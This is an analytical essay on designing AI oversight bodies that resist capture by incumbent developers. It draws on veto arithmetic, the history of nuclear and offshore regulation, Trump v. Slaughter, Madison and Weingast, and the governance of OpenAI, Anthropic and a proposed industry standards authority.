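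A veto used to protect incumbents is worse than a mistaken one. Incumbents sometimes want a model stopped, for example when a newcomer threatens their sales. If each body has its own veto, incumbents need to capture only one, so the design that looked safest carries the 65.7% risk. Separate vetoes protect against the weak enforcement that most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared, but they make it easier to exclude rivals, which was Stigler's worry. Requiring approval from two of the three bodies makes the risk 21.6% in both directions.

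A charter could combine the two rules by letting any one body hold a release for up to 30 days but requiring a second body's agreement for a longer hold. A captured body could still delay a rival's release by a month, so the charter would also have to forbid repeated holds on the same model.

Dividing oversight also leaves each body with less capacity. Suppose one body with 60 testers would detect 70% of dangerous models, and three bodies with 20 testers each would detect 40%. If the three teams' misses are independent, at least one team detects 78% of dangerous models, more than the single body would. If they use the same tests and miss the same models, together they still detect only 40%. Separate teams also need separate secure facilities, and every developer has to give three sets of outsiders access to its models. Sharing facilities and tests would save money, but the teams would again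 tend to miss the same models.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law required the United States Atomic Energy Commission to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and keep it safe. By the early 1970s critics doubted that one agency could do both. At hearings on emergency cooling systems for reactors, some of the government's own experts questioned whether the commission's safety rules were adequate.

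Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave safety and licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The regulator also got its own research office, which was a sensible way to give it technical capacity, but much of the office's work took place in national laboratories that belonged to the agency developing nuclear power.

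The most important early assessment came from a presidential commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, that investigated the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. It found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator, and that a preoccupation with licensing plants had distracted the regulator from wider safety questions. The split had removed a conflicting duty from the statute, but the regulator had inherited rules and staff from its predecessor, and the staff brought their habits with them.

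Kemeny's commission also thought the regulator's leadership was too divided. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator, but President Carter gave the chairman more power instead. This history suggests that a designer should expect little from dividing functions in the first few years. It doesn't show that the split failed, because the accident came only four years later and nobody can say how the old commission would have performed.

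### The Minerals Management Service

For nearly 30 years the Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the American seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and regulated safety. In April 2010 an explosion destroyed BP's Deepwater Horizon rig, killed 11 people and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). Two years earlier, the department's inspector general had reported that employees accepted gifts from energy firms, steered contracts to favoured clients, and had sex and used drugs with people from the firms. The worst misconduct was in an office that sold oil and gas the government had received as royalties, so it is better evidence of a corrupt culture than of bad safety inspections.

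Reviews after the Deepwater Horizon spill recommended separating safety from leasing, as E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* recounts. The Obama administration replaced the Minerals Management Service with three bodies. According to Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle* (2026), one leased the seabed, one enforced safety and environmental rules, and one collected revenue.

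The reorganisation did not produce a strong regulator by itself. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported that the safety bureau had made limited progress on long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated incidents and enforced the rules. Drilling rules and company practice also changed after the spill, which makes it hard to isolate any effect of the split on safety.

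In July 2026 the Trump administration partly reversed this split when Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Revenue collection stays separate. The Interior Department's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* cites more than a decade of experience and promises better coordination and less duplication. An association of offshore developers told AP that having two overlapping agencies had understandably led to inconsistencies and delays.

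Overlap does cause delays. But companies would also complain of delay if the safety bureau were doing its job well, so their complaints don't show whether the merger is wise. Juliette Kayyem, who directed the federal response to the spill, told E&E News that when one agency handles both licensing and safety, the push for licensing starts to overwhelm safety. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office, reports that the administration also proposed to cut the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%. Democratic lawmakers asked the GAO to examine whether the merger was removing the barrier between development and safety.

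Both bureaus had answered to the Interior Secretary throughout. One secretary created the division by order, and another ended it the same way 16 years later, without needing a vote in Congress. A company that wanted the safety bureau weakened could try to persuade the secretary instead of capturing the bureau. An AI law that separates testing from promotion would therefore offer more protection if the two agencies had different superiors and only the legislature could merge them.

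### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Oversight bodies in the American federal government are now harder to place under different superiors. Congress used to protect the heads of some agencies by allowing a president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the FTC's protection.

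The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, judges disputes and sues companies. The Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The majority also doubted that the old arrangement had produced neutral experts. In its view, freeing an agency from the president often makes it more subservient to Congress, and voters find it harder to know whom to blame.

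In dissent, Justice Sotomayor argued that the other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. A president who can fire members at will can defeat a requirement to include both parties by firing everyone from the other party, and can cut short long fixed terms. The FTC had two of its five members left. She listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies likely to lose their independence. The 1974 split gave the promotion of nuclear power and its safety to separate agencies, but on her reading one president could soon dismiss the heads of both.

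A president who uses an overseer for his own purposes can do as much damage as capture by industry, and a company with an ally in the White House may not need to capture the agency. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, worried about what a president could do with many agencies at once. A business out of favour might survive one agency's investigation, then face a hostile rule from the FTC, a case before a third agency and prosecution under a fourth agency's new rule. The president's favoured businesses could hope for leniency from all of them.

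In the table's terms, all the federal agencies now share one weakness. If there is a 20% chance that a president will want a dangerous model released and will replace whoever objects, three federal agencies with separate vetoes have a combined risk of 20.2%. Replacing one with a state agency that has an independent 30% risk would cut this to about 6.4%. The ruling concerns the president's control of federal officers, so it does not let him dismiss a state regulator. Congress could still override the state's law, which would remove the extra protection.

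The Court left some room for exceptions. It suggested that the Federal Reserve may have a special status because of its history, which no AI agency could claim. It also noted that some bodies have no executive power, and that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own work. So Congress could probably protect the head of a body that tests AI models and reports the results to legislators from removal by the president. A federal body that can forbid a release would almost certainly fall under the new rule. Those designing AI oversight in the United States may therefore have to choose between an evaluator that is independent of the president and one that can block a release.

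### A private board under a public supervisor

Thomas proposes a self-regulatory organisation for AI with a board of industry and independent governors, and thinks a private board can avoid that choice. Thomas argues that the board offers the best protection against abrupt policy changes, because every supervising agency is now under presidential control but a president cannot fire the board's members.

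The claim is plausible about dismissal, but Thomas's plan also lets the supervising agency veto new members, reject the budget, edit or replace rules, and sanction the organisation itself. A president who dislikes a board can appoint a supervisor who rejects its budget until it gives way. Thomas would slow this supervisor by limiting edits to listed subjects, requiring published reasons and letting courts review disputes. He could not leave out government supervision entirely, because under American constitutional doctrine a private body's rules cannot bind anyone without government approval.

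The legal protection is also uncertain. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as a private non-profit corporation, but in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rules protecting its members from dismissal. Thomas's governors would be further from government, since the board would elect new members itself. But a statute would name the first independent governors or create the committee that chose them, and the board's rules would have the force of law. A company that lost a case before the board would have good reason to argue that the governors exercise executive power.

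The strongest objection on principle is that a private board is not accountable to voters. If a federal agency approves a model that causes a disaster, voters can punish the president who controls the agency. If a private board approves it, they can punish the president only for the government supervisor's failure to overrule the board, and he can fairly reply that he had little control over it. Giving the supervisor more power would make the president more responsible, but it would also reduce the board's insulation, which is the reason for making it private. The objection is weaker for a board that only tests models and publishes results, since voters and legislators would still decide how to respond.

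### Designs for AI

Thomas's plan already gives the supervisor and the private body some of the same powers. The supervisor could set the private body a deadline for writing a rule, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Both could enforce the rules against developers. If each had an independent 30% risk of capture, the chance that both would be captured would be 9%. But Thomas expects the private body to do the examinations and impose lighter penalties, while the supervisor concentrates on major violations. It would then learn about many violations from the private body's examiners, so a captured private body could keep the supervisor uninformed.

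Thomas would also divide the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new supervisor would evaluate unreleased models, and the national standards agency would continue to develop standards. Both bodies could remain in the Commerce Department, but they would then answer to a single superior, which was also the weakness of the offshore split. Because the division would be set by statute, however, a secretary's order alone could not undo it.

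Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a much broader division. They argue that some advanced AI systems have become centres of power themselves, because they now make consequential decisions and influence what people know, with little human involvement. They call these systems the "Digital Gorilla" and treat them as a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and enterprises. They do not claim that the systems are conscious or deserve legal personhood.

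The framework tracks five kinds of power among the four actors: economic, epistemic (over knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical. It draws on federalism and the separation of powers to recommend "polycentric" governance, in which several centres of authority check one another.

Considering economic and epistemic independence separately helps reveal weaknesses that oversight bodies share. Three bodies with separate budgets might be economically independent, but if they all relied on one company's model to interpret their test results, they would be a single body in epistemic terms. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also point out that data protection, product safety, competition and security officials already have some authority over AI but no common account of who is responsible for what. These officials focus largely on systems already in use, after developers have made the choices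 that are hardest to reverse. Having several bodies oversee systems at that stage does not make up for the lack of one that does so earlier.

The framework is presented as a largely conceptual argument, and its central idea carries a risk for oversight, because once an AI system counts as an actor, a company can more easily blame the system for the company's own decisions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and argues that every consequential decision must have a named human owner.

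They complain that different groups hold the ability to build frontier AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, with nothing connecting them. Companies build the systems and decide whether to release them. Outside evaluators can warn but usually cannot stop anything, and governments have power only within their borders. Oversight of AI is therefore already divided, but it lacks the separate vetoes that would make the division useful against capture.

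Rosenbacke and colleagues want both someone inside each company and a supervisor outside it to be able to veto an AI model. They compare this to a rocket launch, where every station reports in turn and a single "no-go" can hold the launch. The comparison fits a short delay better than a permanent ban. Everyone at the launch site wants the rocket to fly, but a body that can veto an AI model may be acting for the developer's rival.

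They would start small, with each company publishing who holds which powers. A contract could then give an outsider the authority to stop a system, and a law could eventually make the arrangement binding. Their test for any divided design is whether someone has used the power to stop a system, or rehearsed using it in front of independent observers. If three bodies have a legal veto but only one has ever used or rehearsed it, a cautious designer would assume a risk closer to 30% than to 2.7%.

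## Who enforces an anti-capture clause

A veto that nobody is prepared to use restrains nobody, and neither does an anti-capture clause that nobody enforces. A sceptic can extend this into an argument that no such clause can work:

1. Every clause needs someone to interpret and enforce it.
2. The enforcer needs knowledge and resources.
3. Incumbents hold the knowledge and the resources.
4. Incumbents can therefore capture the enforcer, just as they could have captured the overseer.

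Appointing someone to watch the enforcer doesn't help, because the same reasoning applies to the watcher.

### Does the argument work?

Nearly every clause needs an enforcer, but clauses differ in what happens when the enforcer does nothing. If a charter requires a supervisor to remove biased governors, a captured supervisor can defeat the clause by not acting. If the charter instead makes a board's votes void whenever public governors are in the minority, the protection stands until somebody persuades a court to set it aside. Incumbents would need a public ruling in their favour, which is harder to get than a supervisor's inaction.

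The claim about knowledge rests on a confusion between two kinds of knowledge. Only specialists with good access to a model can judge whether it can deceive its testers, and the companies control that access. But anyone with a list of the governors' names and employers can check whether public governors outnumber industry governors.

Courts can enforce a clause without depending on incumbents for resources. American federal judges normally serve for life, and the Constitution forbids Congress to cut their pay, so a developer cannot threaten a judge's income. But courts act only when someone sues, and American courts turn away people whom a breach has not harmed. A charter can reduce this problem by naming parties who may enforce it, such as evaluators and smaller developers, and by covering their legal costs if they win.

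Judges can also have financial ties to the companies before them. Federal law bars a judge from a case if the judge owns even one share in a party to it. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that 131 judges had broken this rule in 685 cases since 2010. Its reporters found the breaches by comparing judges' financial disclosures with court records. This was slow work, but outsiders could do it without special knowledge of the cases. The breaches went on for years because hardly anyone checked. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring the courts to put the disclosures online.

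The sceptic's argument also shows only that an enforcer can be captured, not that it will be. Suppose an overseer has a 30% risk of capture. If incumbents who have captured it have a 10% chance of capturing the clause's enforcer too, the risk that both fail is 3%. If the enforcer relies on the same people and money as the overseer, so that the chance is 80%, the risk is 24%. A legislature would be foolish to treat these risks alike just because neither is zero. The sceptic's reasoning would also condemn laws against bribery, because police officers can take bribes.

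The argument does hold for a clause that forbids "undue influence" on the design of safety tests. Enforcing such a clause requires knowing what the tests would have looked like without the influence, and the developers employ most of the people who could tell.

### Madison's parchment barriers

James Madison raised the general problem in *Federalist* No. 48 (1788), an essay arguing for adopting the United States Constitution. He asked whether it was enough to mark the limits of each branch of government on paper and trust to "these parchment barriers". He thought not, and cited Pennsylvania, whose 1776 constitution set up an elected Council of Censors to check every seven years whether the government had kept within its limits. The council found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, as the constitution required, and had varied judges' salaries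 that were supposed to be fixed. The written rules had not prevented these breaches, even though anyone could have noticed them.

In *Federalist* No. 50, Madison observed that several of the council's leading members had held office in the legislature or the executive during the years under review, so they were judging measures they had supported or opposed. He also knew of no case in which the council's decisions had changed the legislature's practice. The sceptic predicts something similar for AI, that the enforcer will be made up of the people it is supposed to check.

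In Federalist No. 51, Madison proposed giving each branch of government the means and personal motives to resist the others. The same reasoning favours giving the right to enforce an anti-capture clause to someone who loses when it fails. A small developer would have good reason to sue if the leading developers took more seats than the charter allowed, but much less reason to complain about tests that were too easy for everybody, including itself.

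### Weingast and visible breaches

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast explained why some written limits hold. A ruler can often get away with abusing one group if the others stay out of it, and falls only if enough groups resist together. But groups disagree about what counts as abuse. A constitution helps by settling in advance which acts everyone will treat as a breach. Weingast's example is England after 1688, when Whigs and Tories, formerly bitter opponents, agreed on explicit limits to the crown's power.

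In a simplified version, a breach harms one of two groups, which loses 3 units. Resistance works only if both groups resist, and each loses 1 unit by resisting. To avoid that loss, the unharmed group stays out. The victim expects this, so it gives up too. The unharmed group has a reason to help if it thinks the chance of a similar breach against itself is more than one in three, and if resisting together now would prevent that breach. It also has to recognise the present act as a breach and believe that the victim would help it in return.

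Enforcement therefore depends heavily on how visible a breach is. For example, an overseer's board might reverse a breach only if legislators, journalists, evaluators and smaller developers all object. To use invented figures, if each group independently recognises a missing public governor 95% of the time, all four will recognise it in 81% of cases. If each recognises undue influence only half the time, all four will recognise it in 6% of cases. The real gap could be wider, because a group that recognises a breach may still keep quiet if it doubts that the others have recognised it too.

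Weingast did not write about AI oversight, but his account suggests a way to sort the clauses.

| Clause | What would settle whether someone broke it | Can outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Public governors must outnumber industry governors | A list of governors and their employers | Yes |
| No member may have worked for a frontier developer in the past three years | Employment histories | Usually, though people can hide consulting work |
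| No company may supply more than 20% of the body's income | Audited accounts, with an agreed price for donated computing | Yes, if the body publishes them |
| No company may control more than 20% of the votes | Share registers and private contracts | In part |
| No member may have a "material" tie to a developer | Personal finances and a definition of "material" | Rarely |
| Nobody may exert undue influence on an evaluator | What the evaluator would otherwise have concluded | No |

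The easiest clauses to check are also the easiest to satisfy without achieving their purpose. At FINRA, the lead of public governors over industry governors shrank from three to one without breaching the seat rule. Drafters can partly make up for this by pairing a vague standard with a duty whose breach is easy to see. For example, a ban on undue influence could come with a duty to publish every meeting with a developer and every test change requested by a developer. A journalist who learned of an unlisted meeting would then have found a clear breach, even though undue influence itself can't be observed.

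### Entrenchment and repair

Incumbents who cannot break a clause unnoticed may try to amend it. Entrenching the clause makes it harder to amend, even to improve it. The table assumes a board of 12, with four industry members who vote together and eight public members.

| Votes needed to amend | Public votes industry needs to weaken the clause | Votes needed to repair it if industry objects |
|---|---|---|
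| 7 (simple majority) | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 public members |
| 8 (two thirds) | 4 of 8 | All 8 public members |
| 9 (three quarters) | 5 of 8 | All 8 public members and one from industry |

With a three-quarters threshold, industry needs the votes of more than half of the public members to weaken the clause, which is good protection. But industry's four members are now a blocking minority, too few to pass a change but enough to stop one, so they can keep an outdated clause in place indefinitely.

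David Robinson, who recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, said that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks" (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026). If amending a charter requires votes in two successive years, many generations would pass before anyone could correct a threshold based on training computation.

One solution is to require a simple majority to tighten a clause and a three-quarters majority to loosen it. Someone then has to decide which an amendment does. For an exclusion clause, the test can be fairly mechanical. An amendment tightens the clause only if it still bars everyone the old version barred. Replacing a computing threshold with a capability threshold would therefore count as loosening if even one barred company were no longer barred, so the board might have to keep the old rule alongside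 the new one for a while.

A sunset date, on which a rule expires unless somebody renews it, forces a review but makes it easy for opponents to end the rule by blocking renewal. After Watergate, Congress created a procedure for court-appointed prosecutors, later called independent counsels, to investigate senior officials without relying on the officials' own Justice Department. The law had an expiry date, so it could end without a vote to abolish it. It lapsed in 1992, Congress revived it in 1994, and it lapsed for good in 1999, after both parties had seen their own presidents under investigation.

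A safer sunset would apply only to the number in a clause. If the board failed to agree on a new computing threshold every two years, the threshold would fall by half and cover more companies, which would give industry members a reason to agree to a sensible figure. The public members might hold out for the automatic cut even when it was a mistake, but that mistake would be easier to reverse than the loss of the whole clause.

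Requiring outside consent gives someone outside the board a veto over changes. FINRA, for example, generally needs the SEC's approval to change its rules. This stops a captured board from rewriting its own charter, but anyone who controls the outsider, such as a president who controls the agency, also controls the veto. On balance, a designer should entrench the clause's principle and the voting rule, and leave the thresholds to a procedure that can keep up with the technology.

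### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board had unusually strong formal powers. A non-profit controlled the company, most of its directors held no shares, and the directors owed their duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, many of them with shares they were about to sell, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

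Nobody had broken the charter. An outside law firm later concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without staff and computing power, both of which others could take away.

In Weingast's terms, the people who coordinated were the board's opponents. Employees and investors knew what they stood to lose. Legislators and the public had only one vague sentence about candour, and the directors did not publish evidence that might have brought anyone to their defence. The dismissal may still have been wrong, and with better evidence the public might have sided with Altman. But a board that expects to use such a power against a company's wishes needs evidence it can show outsiders and a plan for the following week.

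### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's later restructuring tested whether an outsider could protect a charter. In December 2024 the company proposed a structure in which the non-profit would hold shares but give up control. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced that the non-profit would stay in control. The two officials had leverage because state law makes them guardians of charitable assets. They could ask what the charity was giving up and what it would get in return without understanding how a language model works.

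OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring was a compromise. Investors exchanged shares that limited their returns for ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under the terms agreed with Delaware, the Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release, the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety questions, and Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

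Notice is weaker than consent, because an attorney general who objects still has to go to court. The Foundation's power to remove directors is also weaker than it looks, because nearly all of its own directors sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect and would have been dismissing themselves. Delaware required slightly more separation within a year. Even so, the OpenAI case is the clearest example in AI of a charter protection surviving because someone outside the company could enforce it. It may be hard to repeat, since the attorneys general got their strongest powers from OpenAI's origin as a charity, and most developers began as businesses.

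### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has a different weakness, which is that its trustees' security depends on who can change the arrangement that gives them power. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority. They have no financial stake in the company, so they have fewer conflicts of interest than most directors.

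According to Anthropic's 2023 description, stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees, and the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic sensibly allowed this because the design was experimental and the company expected to need corrections early on. The rising threshold entrenches the trust more firmly as experience accumulates, but the stockholders, who profit from the company, still have the final decision.

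The description gives no percentages. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety commitments, objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that without them outsiders could not judge how easily stockholders could override the trustees. The way a charter counts shares matters too. If a hypothetical charter required 75% of voting shares, and a quarter of all shares carried no vote, the owners of about 56% of the company could change the trust. A public share offering would help settle the matter, because an American company has to file its charter with its prospectus.

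Who can enforce the trust is a bigger concern. A trust set up for a purpose, with no named beneficiary, has to specify who may go to court to uphold it. Anthropic says this right belongs to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of it for long enough, the same parties whose commercial interests the trust is supposed to balance. The public, for whose benefit the trust exists, has no such right. Letting a state attorney general or an independent charity enforce the trust would fix this without much limiting the company's ability to build or test anything.

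### Leaving and refusing to join

A company may be able to avoid a strict overseer by switching to another. American banks had to be supervised, but in 2007 a bank could choose its supervisor. In March of that year Countrywide, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, moved its bank from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to another federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Critics considered the new supervisor more lenient, though its kind of charter also suited a mortgage business. Both agencies charged fees to the banks they supervised and depended on that income, so each had a reason to attract large banks. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2010.

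Refusing to join is even easier when membership is voluntary. In November 2026 six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits the companies to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. It is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

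Refusals can also weaken the rules for the companies that do join. Suppose membership of a voluntary body is worth $100 million a year to each of five developers, in reputation and shared knowledge, and its tests cost each member $80 million in fees and delay. All five join. But each rival outside the body, free to release its models first, costs every member another $30 million. If one developer refuses, membership costs the other four $110 million each and they leave. The body can keep them only by cutting the cost of its rules to below $70 million per member, which weakens the rules for everybody even though no company has captured the body.

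### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Incumbents can also found a body of their own. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most later reporting relies on unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. These reports describe a plan and do not establish that the authority has begun work or adopted a charter. Stan notes that its enforcement powers "have not been set out".

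Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the idea, according to 李's summary of The Information's reporting in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would step in. That makes it harder to accuse them of founding a weak body to escape a strict one, since the government had not offered a strict one.

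The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI, the federal testing centre, lacked the resources to do enough testing, so the authority could add capacity.

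The plan is much less developed on independence. The authority would write the standards that determine which models need evaluation, and 李 reports that its membership rules were still undecided in September. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round. The working group had discussed possible scientific advisers, including Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, but had not approached everyone on its list. Both know the subject extremely well, but the authority would accredit auditors, and METR evaluates the member companies. Christiano would be advising a body that sets rules for OpenAI, whose parent he helps govern. A charter would need recusal rules for people like them, and someone other than the three founders to enforce them.

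Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he accepts that AI needs guardrails and objects to who writes them. Cohere later signed the Paris call alongside two of the companies he had criticised. Madison would have seen him as a useful enforcer because he has a motive to watch the founders and enough expertise to understand what they are doing, but he does not yet have a seat or a right to sue under a charter.

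Competition law gives outsiders some power over the authority. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that it could look like "moat digging". Without a waiver, members of a private body could face antitrust claims if they agreed to stop dealing with a developer that fails its tests, which is the toughest sanction open to such a body. A broad waiver would remove that risk, but it would also remove one of the few outside checks on the founders. A better waiver would cover only published standards and would lapse if the body stopped meeting its own rules on seats and funding.

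The companies had formed a joint body before the authority. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 and promised to advance technical evaluations and enable independent, standardised testing. Other projects are now under way alongside the authority. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports Appia, which will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check, and calls for a stronger CAISI. These efforts may complement one another. But when several bodies can each certify that a developer is responsible, a developer unhappy with one can point to its good standing with another, much as Countrywide could choose its supervisor.

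### What compulsory membership would change

If the law required a company to belong to a named oversight body before releasing a frontier model, a company that refused to join or later left would lose the market. In the example of the five developers, a company would weigh the $80 million cost against all of its American sales instead of a $100 million benefit, so the body could be much stricter. The law would have to name a single body or hold all of them to one standard, because otherwise companies would choose the most lenient one. Brokers have little such choice because FINRA is the only general self-regulatory association for their business.

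Only a legislature can enforce an anti-capture clause. The White House accord is voluntary, and Robinson told the Los Angeles Times that letting the laboratories police themselves was "no substitute for hard law". Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that such a law in the United States would need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to survive a veto. Democrats won at least 56 Senate seats and 250 House seats in November. Even if all of them voted for the law, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives to override a veto by President Trump.

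Australia may have an enforcer sooner. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate binding duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there, including independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting. The plan includes a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that there is no draft law yet and no threshold for who counts as a frontier company. A company could still avoid the duties by leaving Australia. A developer that earns $500 million a year there probably wouldn't leave over a rule that costs it $50 million, but it might if the rule delayed its models everywhere.

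Compulsory membership does not change who holds the knowledge, and it makes the body more valuable to capture. Cohere could ignore a voluntary authority dominated by the three founders and go on selling its models, but if the law made the authority's approval a condition of sale, the founders could use its tests to keep Cohere out of the market. A legislature that makes membership compulsory should therefore write the seat limits, the funding rules and the right to sue into the same statute. Once the founders control a body that everyone has to join, they will have little reason to agree to these protections.
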